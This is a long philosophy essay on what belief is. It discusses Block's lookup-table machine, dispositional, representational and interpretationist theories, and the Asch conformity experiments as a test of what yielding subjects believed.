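Nobody could build the machine in this form. Block roughly estimates that a hundred sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable to refute it. One could amend the definition to exclude systems that rely on such an enormous search, but this would concede his point by adding a condition about what happens inside the system.

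Critics may also say that Block is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who found this out would stop treating his games as evidence of genius, without changing what "genius" means. Similarly, when Block's machine makes a good pun, the credit belongs to whichever programmer thought of it. But if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems for itself, Block would say that its intelligence was its own.

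Block's article is about intelligence, by which he means something like having thought or reason, so we can ask the same question about belief. If the machine types that it is going to rain, and later that somebody should bring in the washing, does it believe that it is going to rain?

A behaviourist who thinks that verbal behaviour is enough for belief has to accept that Block's machine, which takes its replies from a list, has beliefs. One who also requires bodily action can deny this at first, but Block extends the example to a robot. He argues that a robot's senses could distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for every sequence of inputs, including one for fetching an umbrella. The behaviourist cannot easily object that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, because the programmers could make the list longer,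 and people cannot converse for ever either. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel points out that, on a purely behavioural view, a piece of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted exactly like a person who believed this.

A representationalist can say no, because the machine's replies have the wrong kind of inner cause. The sentence "It is going to rain" occurs in a vast number of its stored conversations, but the machine never combines it with other information to reach a conclusion. Its remark about the washing comes from the same stored conversation, not from an inference. This answer does not require all believers to be like humans inside. Block allows that Martians with psychological mechanisms quite different from ours could be intelligent, since ruling out one way of producing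 behaviour leaves many others.

Schwitzgebel cannot give the representationalist's reason for denying that Block's machine has beliefs. He calls his view superficialist because what makes something a belief, on this view, doesn't depend on the believer's low-level workings. If a machine that looked up its replies somehow had all the right experiences and mental transitions, he would have to count it as a believer. But he also holds that something with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between believer. Assuming that Block's machine has none, his view implies that it doesn't fully believe it is going to rain, because it never pictures the wet washing or feels surprised when the sky clears.

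Schwitzgebel thinks belief should include experience because we care about more than what people do. A woman who asks whether a friend likes her new boyfriend's dungarees wants to know the friend's private judgments as well as what the friend will say. But he concedes that we often care more about behaviour than about inner life, and says he has no strong objection to a practical case for a purely behavioural account. Mainly with robots and language models in mind, he also suggests the term "belief*" for a state that requires the right behaviour but not experience. Block's machine could have a belief* that it is going to rain, but nobody could tell from its typed replies alone whether it also had the experiences Schwitzgebel requires for belief.

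### Assuming that people make sense

People can agree about what someone believes even though her behaviour fits many different beliefs. Davidson's explanation is that interpreters start with assumptions about the person, which he calls principles of charity. As O'Brien (2006) sets out Davidson's view in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, interpreters must assume that she acts for reasons, that these reasons are rationally related to what she believes, and that most of what she believes is true.

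They would help the neighbour explain Tom's umbrella. If the sky is clear and he has just heard a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain, she should assume that he puts the chance at about 0.1. His umbrella then makes sense only if he has an unusual reason to stay dry, and she will notice that the jacket could be that reason. By assuming that his belief is reasonable, she can work out what he wants.

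Charity also guides the interpretation of speech. W. V. Quine, from whom Davidson took much of the method, considers someone who answers a question with "Yes and no". We suppose that he takes the question in one sense when he says yes and in another when he says no, because we are more likely to have misinterpreted him than he is to accept such an obvious contradiction. Davidson is an interpretationist, so he thinks such assumptions help determine what a person believes, as well as helping us find it out.

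Dennett uses a similar assumption to make predictions. In *Intentional Systems*, he argues that someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can still predict many of its moves by working out which move would give it the best chance of winning from the current position. When such a prediction fails for a person, Dennett says, we first suppose that she missed some information or wants something unexpected. If she remains unpredictable, we may stop treating her as a rational agent and rely on what we know of her habits.

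Inconsistent behaviour is a problem for both of them. Suppose Omar, who minds rain and umbrellas exactly as much as Nadia does, accepts the even bet on rain but leaves his umbrella at home. The bet makes sense only if he thinks the chance of rain is above 0.5. Leaving the umbrella makes sense only if 5*p* < 2, so he must think the chance is below 0.4. No single value of *p* fits both choices. The neighbour could suppose that Omar minds getting wet less than she thought, that he changed his mind in between, or that he enjoys gambling. Assuming that he is rational gives her a reason to look for such an explanation, but no basis for choosing one.

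Daniel presents the same problem. An interpreter could make him more consistent by saying either that he believes in equal respect and his manners are a leftover habit, or that he doesn't believe in it and has misjudged himself. By the principle of charity, she should reduce the conflict, but the principle doesn't settle whether to give more weight to what he says or to how he treats waiters. She may not be able to explain the conflict away, since Daniel is sincere and his tendencies are stable.

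Some philosophers conclude that a state is not a belief if it doesn't have to be consistent with the person's other beliefs. Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?*, quotes Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft as saying that anyone who claims to have found beliefs that need not fit with the rest is talking about something other than belief. O'Brien disagrees. He describes an imaginary city, Gullible, whose citizens feel morally bound to believe whatever anyone tells them. Mischievous tourists have told them so many falsehoods that contradictory beliefs are widespread. The citizens say they expect no rain, but take their raincoats. They argue vehemently that meat is murder, then enjoy steak tartare with the tourists. O'Brien thinks that because we know about their moral code and how the tourists have exploited it, we can understand them as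 holding both beliefs in each pair, with at most one of them in mind at a time.

O'Brien's example makes it plausible that people can hold many contradictory beliefs and still be intelligible. It is less clear that we could understand them if they didn't also hold many consistent beliefs. The raincoats are evidence that the citizens expect rain only if we assume that they believe raincoats keep rain off and have no firm belief to the contrary. Davidson allows for inconsistent beliefs as long as most of a person's beliefs are consistent. O'Brien's description also leaves open whether a citizen with a raincoat holds both contradictory beliefs or is in between believing and not believing that it will rain.

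### Minimal rationality

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argues in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that the usual standard is far too high for any creature with limited time and memory. Even checking whether one's beliefs are consistent can be impossible. A truth table for *n* independent propositions has 2ⁿ lines, so a table for 138 propositions has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak calculates that a computer could not finish the table in twenty billion years, even if it checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. People have many more than 138 beliefs, so if belief required perfect consistency, nobody could use a truth table to check that they met the requirement.

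Cherniak proposes a weaker condition. To have beliefs, a person must draw *some* of the appropriate inferences from them, act on them in *some* of the appropriate ways and *sometimes* remove inconsistencies. An ordinary person who forgets, overlooks things and contradicts herself therefore still has many beliefs. O'Brien objects that Cherniak doesn't take account of Davidson's claim that errors make sense only against a rational background. But Cherniak and Davidson may not disagree much, since Cherniak also requires a believer to be rational some of the time.

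Daniel easily meets Cherniak's condition, since he votes, tips and argues as someone who believed in equal respect would. But meeting it does not settle whether he believes in equal respect. The condition requires a believer to act on a belief only some of the time, so Daniel may believe in equal respect and fail to act on it with waiters. It also requires a believer to notice only some conflicts, so he may instead believe that waiters deserve less respect and fail to notice that his speeches contradict this. A standard of perfect consistency would rule out both interpretations, but it would be less realistic.

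## The Asch experiments as a test case

Daniel and Omar are invented, but psychologists have studied real people whose words conflict with what they can plainly see. In the best-known experiments, Solomon Asch asked students to compare the lengths of lines after they heard several other people give the same wrong answer. The students often repeated it. Asch and his colleagues interviewed them immediately afterwards (*Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch, 1956), and the interviews give some evidence of what the students believed about the lines.

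### Comparing lines

Each subject sat in a classroom with seven to nine other students. The experimenter put up two cards, one with a single line and the other with three lines, numbered 1 to 3. The students called out in turn which of the three was as long as the single line. The other students were confederates who had agreed beforehand to give the same wrong answer in twelve of the eighteen trials, which Asch called the critical trials. The subject sat second from last, so he heard all but one of the others before he answered.

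In the first critical trial, the single line was 3 inches long, and the three lines measured 3¾, 4¼ and 3 inches. The right answer was line 3, but the confederates all said line 1. In later trials they were wrong by as much as 1¾ inches. They answered correctly in the other six trials, which made them more believable. They had instructions not to argue with the subject or look surprised at his answers.

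Asch tested 123 male students at three colleges, and they gave wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of the critical trials. Another 37 students wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. Less than 1 per cent of those answers were wrong, so the comparisons were not hard in themselves.

Twenty-nine subjects, or 24 per cent, never gave a wrong answer in a critical trial, six gave one every time, and the other 88 were wrong in some critical trials and right in others. Jetten and Hornsey (2014) point out in *The line between conformity and resistance* that subjects resisted the group about twice as often as they gave in to it. According to *The Psychologist*, none of the twenty textbooks in one review mentioned that 95 per cent of subjects defied the group at least once.

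A subject's early answers predicted his later ones well. The second half of the session repeated the first, with six critical trials in each. Subjects who made no errors in the first half averaged 0.33 errors in the second, while those who made six averaged 5.7. An observer could therefore predict much of what a subject would say in front of the group without knowing what he believed.

Later experiments have produced similar results. For *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the study with 210 subjects in total and five confederates in each group, and found an error rate of 33 per cent. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, a record of attempts to replicate Asch's work, lists a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which subjects followed the group in 35.4 per cent of critical trials.

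### What the subjects said afterwards

The interviewer began by asking about the experience, then explained the trick. He showed the lines again to subjects who had made six or more errors and asked why they had answered as they did. Asch drew on these interviews to describe three main ways of yielding to the group. He regarded the classification as provisional, and many subjects did not fit neatly into it.

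We might call some subjects *compliers*. They saw the lines clearly and did not accept the group's answer as better than their own, but they could not bear to stand out. Asch's "classic example" was a student who yielded eight times. The student said that the group's answers had kept looking wrong to him and that he had mainly wanted to merge into the group.

Others were *deferrers*, who decided that so many people could not be mistaken. One, a twenty-year-old student, yielded ten times. He had poor physical coordination and had come to expect to do badly in tests of physical skill. He said that the line he had first chosen often still looked best to him, but he figured that the others were right. He claimed not to mind disagreeing with people.

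A very few were *unaware yielders*, who apparently did not know that they had yielded. One subject went along with the group in all but one trial and insisted that he had never given an answer he thought was wrong. Asch doubted that the lines had looked different to such subjects. He thought it more likely that they had tried to see what the group saw, become confused and adopted its answer without noticing, but he had no direct test of this.

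Asch also met subjects who thought the group was probably right but contradicted it anyway. One of them, who yielded only once, explained, "I'd say I was wrong, but I answered as I saw." He thought the experiment required him to report what he saw. He and the subjects who deferred to the group had much the same opinion of it, but different ideas of what they were supposed to report. So even a correct answer did not guarantee that the subject believed it.

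We should be careful about relying on the interviews, because the subjects were still under pressure during them. When asked how often they had gone against their own first choice, 58 of them reported, on average, four fewer errors than they had made. Asch thought most of this underreporting came from reluctance to admit yielding. Many subjects became more open once they knew about the trick, but by then they also knew the right answers, which could have affected how they remembered their doubts.

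### What a yielder believed

Suppose a complier, a deferrer and an unaware yielder all say "one" in the first critical trial. Do they believe that line 1 matches?

The complier believes that line 3 matches, though he gives the group's answer. Dispositionalists, representationalists and interpretationists can all agree about this. A dispositionalist would say that he has most of the dispositions that go with the belief. He would choose line 3 if he were alone, expect a ruler to confirm it and silently disagree with the group. His failure to say "three" is an excused non-manifestation, because his fear of standing out keeps the disposition from showing. The excuse is a good one by Schwitzgebel's rough test, since it covers only what he says in front of the group. If we know that he believes line 3 matches, we can still predict what he will do elsewhere.

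A representationalist would say that the complier has formed a representation that line 3 matches, and that he says "one" because he wants to fit in. An interpretationist would start by assuming that he believes the truth about something in plain view, then look for a desire that makes sense of his answer. The desire to avoid embarrassment easily explains it.

In Asch's own example, the student who wanted to merge into the group also said he had followed it because he figured he was probably wrong. He doubted his eyesight at times, and his doubt grew as the trials went on. At other times he had a "violent reaction" and was sure the others were mistaken. Fear may explain most of his answers, but we can't be certain that he would have written "three" every time if he had been alone.

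The deferrer has changed his mind, at least for the moment. He would probably choose line 1 in private as well, and would be surprised if he measured the lines and found he was wrong. Line 3 still looks right to him, which has to count for something on a dispositional account that includes conscious experience, but it needn't count for much. People who know about an optical illusion go on seeing it without believing what they see, and several of Asch's subjects thought they were in this position.

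A representationalist has to distinguish two of the deferrer's representations, his perception that line 3 matches and his conclusion from the group's answers that line 1 does. The conclusion is more plausibly his belief because he relies on it when he decides what to say. To defend this answer, a representationalist must explain how beliefs differ from perceptions that a person rejects.

The deferrer is most awkward for an interpretationist, because the principle of charity supports conflicting interpretations of him. We should say he believes line 3 matches if we assume that most of his beliefs are true, especially about things in front of him, but we may have to say he believes it doesn't match if we assume that he reasons well. Students judging alone were wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time. If seven people judged independently with that error rate, the probability that all seven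 would be wrong would be 0.007⁷, or less than one in 10¹⁵. A subject who trusted the others to judge for themselves therefore had a strong reason to doubt his own eyes, though a weaker one if he suspected them of copying whoever spoke first, as many subjects did. An interpreter who knows this can make sense of the deferrer's false belief, but only after listening to his explanation.

The unaware yielder's belief is harder to identify, because his story fits more than one possibility. Line 1 may have looked equal to the standard line. It may have looked too long, but in his confusion he may have sincerely judged it equal. Or he may have knowingly gone along with the group and hidden this from himself by the time of the interview, fifteen or twenty minutes later. Asch mentions the last possibility when discussing subjects who were astonished to learn what they had said.

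If the student saw line 1 as equal, or sincerely judged that it was, a dispositionalist could say he believed it matched, provided he was ready to act and think accordingly. It would not matter which process had produced this readiness. A representationalist would agree, but would want to know whether the error began in his vision or in his judgement. If he had knowingly complied and then forgotten, both would say he had believed line 3 matched when he answered. An interpretationist would struggle to choose between these three explanations, since the student's answers and later denial fit them all. Unless further evidence favours one, there may be no single best interpretation, and so, on this view, no fact about which line he believed matched.

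One of Asch's subjects may have been in between believing and not believing that the group was right. He yielded eight times and said that he had been "visually sure" he was right but had judged that he was certainly wrong, which suggests that he was deferring to the group. But he also gave his own answer a few times, hoping the others would join him, and meant to ask for another look at the cards. He swore to himself that he was right, and later became convinced that seven other people couldn't be wrong. A representationalist might say that he had two conflicting beliefs, or that his belief changed during the session. A dispositionalist could accept that his dispositions changed, and add that at some moments they may have fitted neither belief well.

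### Telling fear from a changed mind

To find out whether a subject is a complier or a deferrer, we need to observe him when his fear and his opinion would lead to different answers. We can see how to do this by separating what he believes from what he wants, as with the umbrellas. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to the group's answer being right, *r* how much he cares about being right, and *s* how much he would dislike standing out. For simplicity, suppose he has ruled out the third answer, so that he assigns his own a probability of 1 − *p*.

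Going along with the group is worth *pr* to him, and disagreeing is worth (1 − *p*)*r* − *s*, so he goes along if *s* > (1 − 2*p*)*r*. Someone who gives the group's answer a probability of only 0.1 will yield if *s* is greater than 0.8*r*. If we make it less embarrassing to disagree, or more rewarding to be right, he will eventually say what he thinks. But someone who gives the group's answer a probability of 0.9 will yield even if he doesn't mind standing out at all, and paying him for correct answers would only give him more reason to yield.

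Asch reduced the embarrassment in a version of the experiment with fourteen subjects. Each subject arrived late, and the experimenter gave him an excuse to write his answers instead of saying them aloud. He still heard the others' answers. The error rate fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of what it had been. These subjects heard the same wrong answers as those in the main experiment, so they had as much reason to think the group was right. The drop therefore suggests that many of the original errors came from fear of disagreeing aloud.

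Some of those who still made errors may not have changed their minds. All but one of the fourteen expected the experimenter to compare their written answers with the group's, so they could still have worried about looking foolish. The sample was also small, and Asch thought the comparison with the main experiment fell short of statistical proof. Because different people took part in the two versions, we can't tell from the result which of the original 123 would have written something different from what they said.

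Franzen and Mader instead paid subjects for correct answers, and the error rate fell from 33 to 25 per cent. We would expect this if some subjects had been hiding what they thought. The remaining errors might have come from deferrers, or from compliers who cared more about avoiding embarrassment than about the money. The two researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) that the payments were small and that larger ones might reduce conformity further.

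Giving the subject an ally is a less useful test. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching text, a single ally can be enough to weaken the pressure from a majority. But an ally who gives the right answer makes it less lonely to disagree and also gives the subject a reason to think the majority is wrong. A complier and a deferrer might therefore both start giving the right answer, for different reasons.

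Asch also varied how wrong the group was. In an experiment with eighteen subjects, about 57 per cent of answers were wrong when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch, but only about 26 per cent when they differed by three quarters of an inch. If subjects had cared only about fitting in, the size of the difference should not have mattered. People seem to have yielded more readily when they could more easily imagine being mistaken. This does not cleanly separate compliers from deferrers, since even someone who mostly wants to avoid embarrassment will give in more easily if he has some doubt.

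In another version, the experimenter told eleven subjects in advance that he would measure the lines at the end and show which answers had been right. The error rate was 36.7 per cent, almost the same as in the main experiment. Deferrers would have had no reason to change their answers, because they expected the measurement to show that the group was right. But several subjects who yielded said they had not thought about the measurement during the trials, so we can't conclude that everyone who yielded was a deferrer.

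When the interviewer showed the lines again to subjects who had often yielded, they all chose correctly. Their choices don't prove that they had known the right answer all along. The interviewer had just told them that the group's answers were part of a trick, so a subject who had deferred to the group no longer had any reason to trust it. To learn what he had believed, the interviewer would have needed to ask him privately, before explaining the trick, which line he thought a ruler would show to be equal.

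Asch did ask subjects about a ruler before the explanation, but only about the trials in which they had disagreed with the group. Among those who had made eight to eleven errors, 41 per cent said they had felt a ruler would prove them right in those trials, compared with 87 per cent of those who had made none. Frequent yielders were therefore less confident in general, which suggests that fear does not fully explain their yielding. Asch did not ask about the answers subjects gave when they yielded, so he could not put the question to the six who had yielded every time.

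### Predicting the next answer

The table below gives the answers we should expect in the first critical trial from people who clearly fit one of these descriptions. Asch's results support the last column, at least for the frequent yielders, but he did not test the predictions in the middle column on the subjects he had classified.

| Subject | Answer in front of the group | Private answer about what a ruler would show, before the explanation | Answer after the explanation |
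|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Line 1 | Line 3 | Line 3 |
| Deferrer | Line 1 | Line 1 | Line 3 |
| Unaware yielder who sincerely judged that line 1 matched | Line 1 | Probably line 1 | Line 3 |
| Subject who resists but thinks the group is right | Line 3 | Line 1 | Line 3 |

Ascribing a belief to a subject is most useful for predicting his private answer. We can often predict what he will say aloud from what he has already said, and we can expect almost everyone to answer correctly once they know about the trick. But people with the same public record may give different answers in private. For example, the deferrer with poor coordination yielded ten times. So did another student, who said he had felt a need to conform and had not thought his answers were correct. Their public answers alone give us no reason to expect them to differ in private. If we know that the first believed the group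 and the second did not, we can expect the first to choose the group's line in private and the second to choose the line he thinks is correct.

We learn what Asch's subjects believed only by finding out more about their dispositions, in this case by asking them. But ascribing a belief is still useful, because it lets us predict things that nobody asked about. If a subject who deferred to the group really believed that line 1 matched, he would probably have bet on it, been surprised when a ruler showed otherwise, and cut a piece of wood to the wrong length if he had used the line as a guide.

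Ascribing beliefs to them also helps to explain their public answers. The deferrer said "one" because he believed it was right, and on Davidson's view this explains his answer if the belief helped to cause it. The complier answered for a different reason, and his belief about the line only made the answer uncomfortable to give. Someone who said both of them "believed the group" would predict their public answers correctly but would be wrong about why the complier gave his.

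Ascribing a belief helps much less with the student who was visually sure of one answer but had judged that another was right. If we say that he believed the group, we would not expect him to keep swearing that he was right, but if we say that he didn't, we would have trouble explaining why he was so convinced that seven other people could not be wrong. Even in private, he might choose line 3 if we asked which line looked equal and line 1 if we asked which he thought would measure equal. To predict both answers, we would need to know how the lines looked to him and what he had concluded from the group.

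## Rival accounts of people whose words and acts conflict

Some people are divided for years over things that matter more than the lines on a card that Asch's student had to judge. Philosophers disagree about what such people believe, and two cases illustrate most of the disagreement.

Schwitzgebel invents the case of Juliet in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. She is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence about race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and often. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her, and a clever remark surprises her more from a black student than from a white or Asian one. Her bias affects her grading, and when she helps to hire an office manager, a black applicant has to do more to convince her. She may know all this and try to make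 up for it, but she can't watch herself all day, and her efforts sometimes turn into condescension.

The other case comes from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. A visitor, whom we can call Hanna, walks onto a glass walkway high above a canyon. She trembles, even though she judges that the glass will hold her and would not be standing on it otherwise.

### Believing what they say

Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman both argue that Juliet simply believes the races are equally intelligent, and Hanna that the walkway is safe, because that is what each sincerely judges. They think belief belongs to the part of our mental life that responds to evidence and argument, whereas trembling and snap impressions come from habit and association.

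Zimmerman supports it by looking at how we criticise people. If someone absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be, we wouldn't call him ignorant or try to persuade him that the bin has moved, as we might if he believed it was still there. The argument works well for Hanna too, since nobody would try to stop her trembling by proving that the glass is strong.

Schwitzgebel replies that our assessment of Juliet is mixed. We can praise her for weighing the evidence well, but not for having an egalitarian attitude while she is grading. We can accuse her of assuming that black students are less able, and a well-timed argument might even stop her from underrating a particular essay.

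Schwitzgebel also objects on practical grounds that if Juliet's beliefs are free of racism whenever her considered judgments are, people can too easily conclude that they aren't racist. He admits that this part of the dispute is to some extent about words. The objection is a reason to use "belief" in one way rather than another, but it adds no new facts about Juliet, and Zimmerman could condemn her bias just as firmly without calling it a belief.

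### Belief and alief

If Juliet believes what she says, something else must explain her surprise at the clever remark. Gendler calls it an "alief", an automatic response that links how something strikes a person with a feeling and an urge to act. Hanna believes the walkway is safe, but the sight of the drop triggers an alief that includes fear and an urge to get off. According to Gendler, evidence changes beliefs, while aliefs change through habit. On this view, Hanna might still tremble after reading an engineer's report but stop after a month of working on the walkway.

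Schwitzgebel thinks Gendler draws her distinction too sharply. After he starts parking in a new place, he may turn the right way without thinking when he leaves his office that same evening. Ashby Plant and colleagues reported in 2009 that implicit prejudice against black people fell sharply among people who had seen a lot of Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Considered judgments, meanwhile, can be hard to change. Schwitzgebel imagines that Juliet's egalitarianism is tied to her liberal politics, and he doubts that people with such commitments would readily revise them if the evidence changed.

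Juliet's bias also includes judgments. She concludes that one applicant is less capable than another and acts on that conclusion. Hanna does not conclude that the glass is dangerous, and would probably tell a nervous friend that it was safe to follow her. Alief therefore describes Hanna much better than it describes Juliet.

Even Hanna's case may not require a new kind of mental state. J. Robert Thompson, in *Believe It or Not*, warns that the reasons for adding one new class of belief-like states would equally support adding many others. He would rather explain such cases using belief and the other familiar categories. For Hanna, fear may be enough, since people often fear things they don't think are dangerous.

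### Believing what their acts show

A black student choosing courses cares more about how Juliet grades than about what she says in debates. He might reasonably conclude that she believes black people are less intelligent, despite what she says. David Hunter defends this kind of answer, arguing that people can have "alienated" beliefs, which they judge to be false or unjustified, much as a smoker can want a cigarette but reject the desire.

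Jack Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues against giving priority to speech. He thinks belief cannot by nature be tied both to what we say and to what we do, so when the two conflict, we have to choose between them. He calls the view that favours speech and conscious judgment "intellectualism". One apparently strong reason for it is that beliefs are intelligent states, and only states involved in language and conscious thought seem sophisticated enough to count as intelligent.

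We can't dismiss Juliet's reactions merely because they are quick, since much intelligent behaviour is automatic. Schwitzgebel points out that logic teachers spot a fallacy in a student's homework at a glance, and that people in conversation make witty remarks that surprise even themselves. But this gives us no reason to ignore Juliet's considered judgments, which shape what she argues for and how she responds to openly racist remarks. If Hunter is right, she should also be able to say, "I believe black people are less intelligent, but that belief is false," yet hardly anyone talks like this.

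Hanna's case adds a difficulty because her acts conflict with one another. Her trembling suggests she thinks the walkway is dangerous, but her walking on it suggests she thinks it is safe. We could count only what she does for reasons, which would exclude the trembling and give the sensible answer that she believes the walkway is safe. But the same rule would count both Juliet's grading and her arguments for equality, so it would not help us decide what she believes.

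### Believing both

If sincere assertion and a broad pattern of spontaneous reactions are each enough for belief, then Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. Schwitzgebel tentatively attributes this view to Brie Gertler. He compares it to calling a computer both reliable and unreliable when it crashes only after printing. That description is confusing until we add when the computer crashes, and then the description is redundant. On Schwitzgebel's own account, nobody could fully believe both things, because nobody could closely match the dispositional stereotypes for both beliefs at once.

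Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a more informative version, in which people store beliefs in separate fragments that need not be consistent with one another. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could hold all three beliefs as long as he didn't think about them together. In the same way, Juliet might store an egalitarian belief that controls her speech and planning, and a racist one that controls her quicker reactions.

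This lets us predict when each kind of behaviour will occur. But Lewis could correct his mistake by considering the three beliefs together, whereas Juliet may be well aware of her conflict and still have it. We would also need to identify her fragments before we see how she acts. If we assign each act to a fragment only afterwards, we have only redescribed her behaviour.

Schwitzgebel adds that storing a representation isn't enough for belief even on representationalist theories. Early stages of visual processing involve representations that nobody counts as beliefs. A belief has to be integrated with the rest of a person's thinking, and if neither of Juliet's representations is well integrated, a representationalist could also say that she is in between believing and not believing.

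### Different answers for different people

Schwitzgebel himself holds that Juliet is in between believing and not believing in equality. If we only want to know which side she will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in it. If one black student asks another whether to take her class, the other can fairly reply that Juliet doesn't believe in equality, but neither answer is adequate as a general description of her.

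By contrast, he grants that Hanna believes the walkway is safe. She departs from the stereotype only in a narrow range of ways, which her fear arguably excuses, and she still draws the conclusions that go with thinking the walkway is safe.

The philosopher Miri Albahari goes further with a contextual approach, on which the right diagnosis varies from case to case. Hanna and Juliet are different enough to make this attractive. But without some principle for choosing between diagnoses, we could defend any answer after the fact. Schwitzgebel's treatment of Hanna suggests a rough principle, which is to consider how many kinds of situation the conflict affects and whether it changes the conclusions a person draws.

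The idea of in-between belief is not always easy to apply. Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads an email saying the bridge on his way to work is closed, but drives towards it the next morning and again the day after. Schwitzgebel prefers to say that Ben *knows* all along that the bridge is closed but only in-between believes it, because he takes knowing to be a capacity and believing to be a tendency. Most epistemologists would reject this because they think knowing something requires believing it.

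Moore and Botterill object that Schwitzgebel groups together people whose minds are failing in different ways. Someone who has nearly forgotten Konstantin's name still stores it but has trouble retrieving it. Ben may have failed to retrieve the news about the bridge while he drove out of habit. They think Juliet has both an egalitarian belief and an informational state she isn't conscious of. They compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing an object but can still walk round it.

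Their Juliet differs from the one described here. She thinks all races are equally beautiful, and her bias shows in her responses to pictures. An unconscious state that affects the body might explain these responses, but it explains less convincingly how the other Juliet grades essays and compares applicants.

The distinction between storage and access is still useful. A note on the dashboard would probably solve Ben's problem, while a reminder of the evidence for equality would do little to help Juliet. A dispositionalist can also predict this by listing how each would respond to a reminder, but would not yet have explained why their responses differ.

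### Experiments that seem to need stored beliefs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the core of representationalism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that experimental psychology supports it because stored representations explain findings that a dispositionalist can only describe.

One of their main examples is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. The subjects did a pointless task, turning knobs a quarter turn at a time until the knobs were back where they had started. The experimenters then asked them to tell people waiting to take part that the study was fun, and offered some subjects $20 for this lie and others only $1. When the subjects later rated how much they had liked the task, those paid $1 gave it higher ratings.

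The better-paid subjects didn't rate the task higher, so rewards don't simply make people like a task. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict and may change one of them to get rid of the discomfort. A subject paid $20 could tell himself that he had lied for good money, but one paid $1 believed both that he was a decent person and that he had lied for almost nothing. He could stop thinking of himself as a liar by coming to believe that the task was fun.

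Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are inner states that interact because of what they represent. They apply this account to Geraldine, who criticised her friend's parenting over lunch. On their view, she stores both the belief that her own son smokes marijuana and the belief that he doesn't. Talk of teenagers and drugs activates both beliefs, and she relieves her discomfort by condemning someone else.

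A dispositionalist can accept these results. The subjects who received $1 came to have more of the dispositions that go with thinking the task was fun, and people in general are disposed to feel uneasy when they seem to have acted badly. This describes what happened, but it doesn't explain what produced the unease or why it led to this particular change. The experiment gives some support to the idea that an inner process responded to the content of the subjects' beliefs, but it doesn't show that each belief was a separate stored sentence.

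Their evidence about bias includes the finding that people avoid information that counts against their beliefs. They also cite the "sleeper effect", in which people reject a claim because of its source but find it more convincing later, when they no longer connect the two. They ask how a disposition could grow stronger if nobody ever exercised it. This can happen, as when a rubber band becomes more brittle in a drawer without anyone stretching it. But a change in the rubber explains the brittleness, so we should expect some change in the person to explain the growing conviction.

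The way a person represents something can matter as well as what she represents. In an experiment from 1956, people who had to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack of cards were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, though both groups were looking for the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the second group was slower because it had to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart".

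In a 2012 study of inference, subjects read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When a 3 was flashed too briefly for them to notice, they responded faster to an 8, but an 8 did not speed their responses to a 3. A simple association between the numbers might have sped responses in both directions, so the result suggests that unconscious inference follows the structure of the sentence.

Schwitzgebel can allow for all this. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he imagines an alien, Alpha-1, who acts, feels and thinks exactly like someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. He thinks we should say Alpha-1 believes it, even if we know nothing about how its mind works. So stored representations might cause people's dispositions without being what belief consists in.

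This reply prevents the experiments from refuting dispositionalism, but it leaves another theory to explain their results. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that if representations explain how beliefs form, change and lead to further beliefs, a science of the mind should count those representations as the beliefs. Schwitzgebel prefers to use the word "belief" for what people care about when they ascribe beliefs. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology, but he has not offered a dispositional explanation of the results.

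### Whether beliefs have stereotypes

Most people who believed that a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink from it, but Socrates believed this and drank. Moore and Botterill use his example to argue that beliefs produce behaviour only in combination with everything else a person thinks and wants, and that most beliefs therefore have no dispositional stereotype.

They divide beliefs into three loose groups. Some, such as the belief that it is raining, usually lead to predictable behaviour because most people share the relevant desires. Joe's belief about the beer is like this, though a strict teetotaller who found beer in the fridge might throw it out. Other beliefs affect behaviour in too many ways to list. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may jump out of bed, go back to sleep or, if she is at an airport, do something else. Beliefs in a third group, such as the belief that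 Napoleon died on St Helena, hardly affect most people's behaviour.

Moore and Botterill conclude that a belief is information, which people can use in countless ways. They compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two places by how long each means of transport takes to cover it.

Their objection is weakest for the belief about Napoleon. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include experiences and inferences, so someone with this belief should be surprised to read that Napoleon died in Paris and ready to conclude that he died on an island. The belief about the time is more of a problem for Schwitzgebel's account. Once we know what someone wants, we can usually say what she will do if she thinks it is 6.30. But we seem to work this out from what the belief is *about*, not from a stereotype of people who have it.

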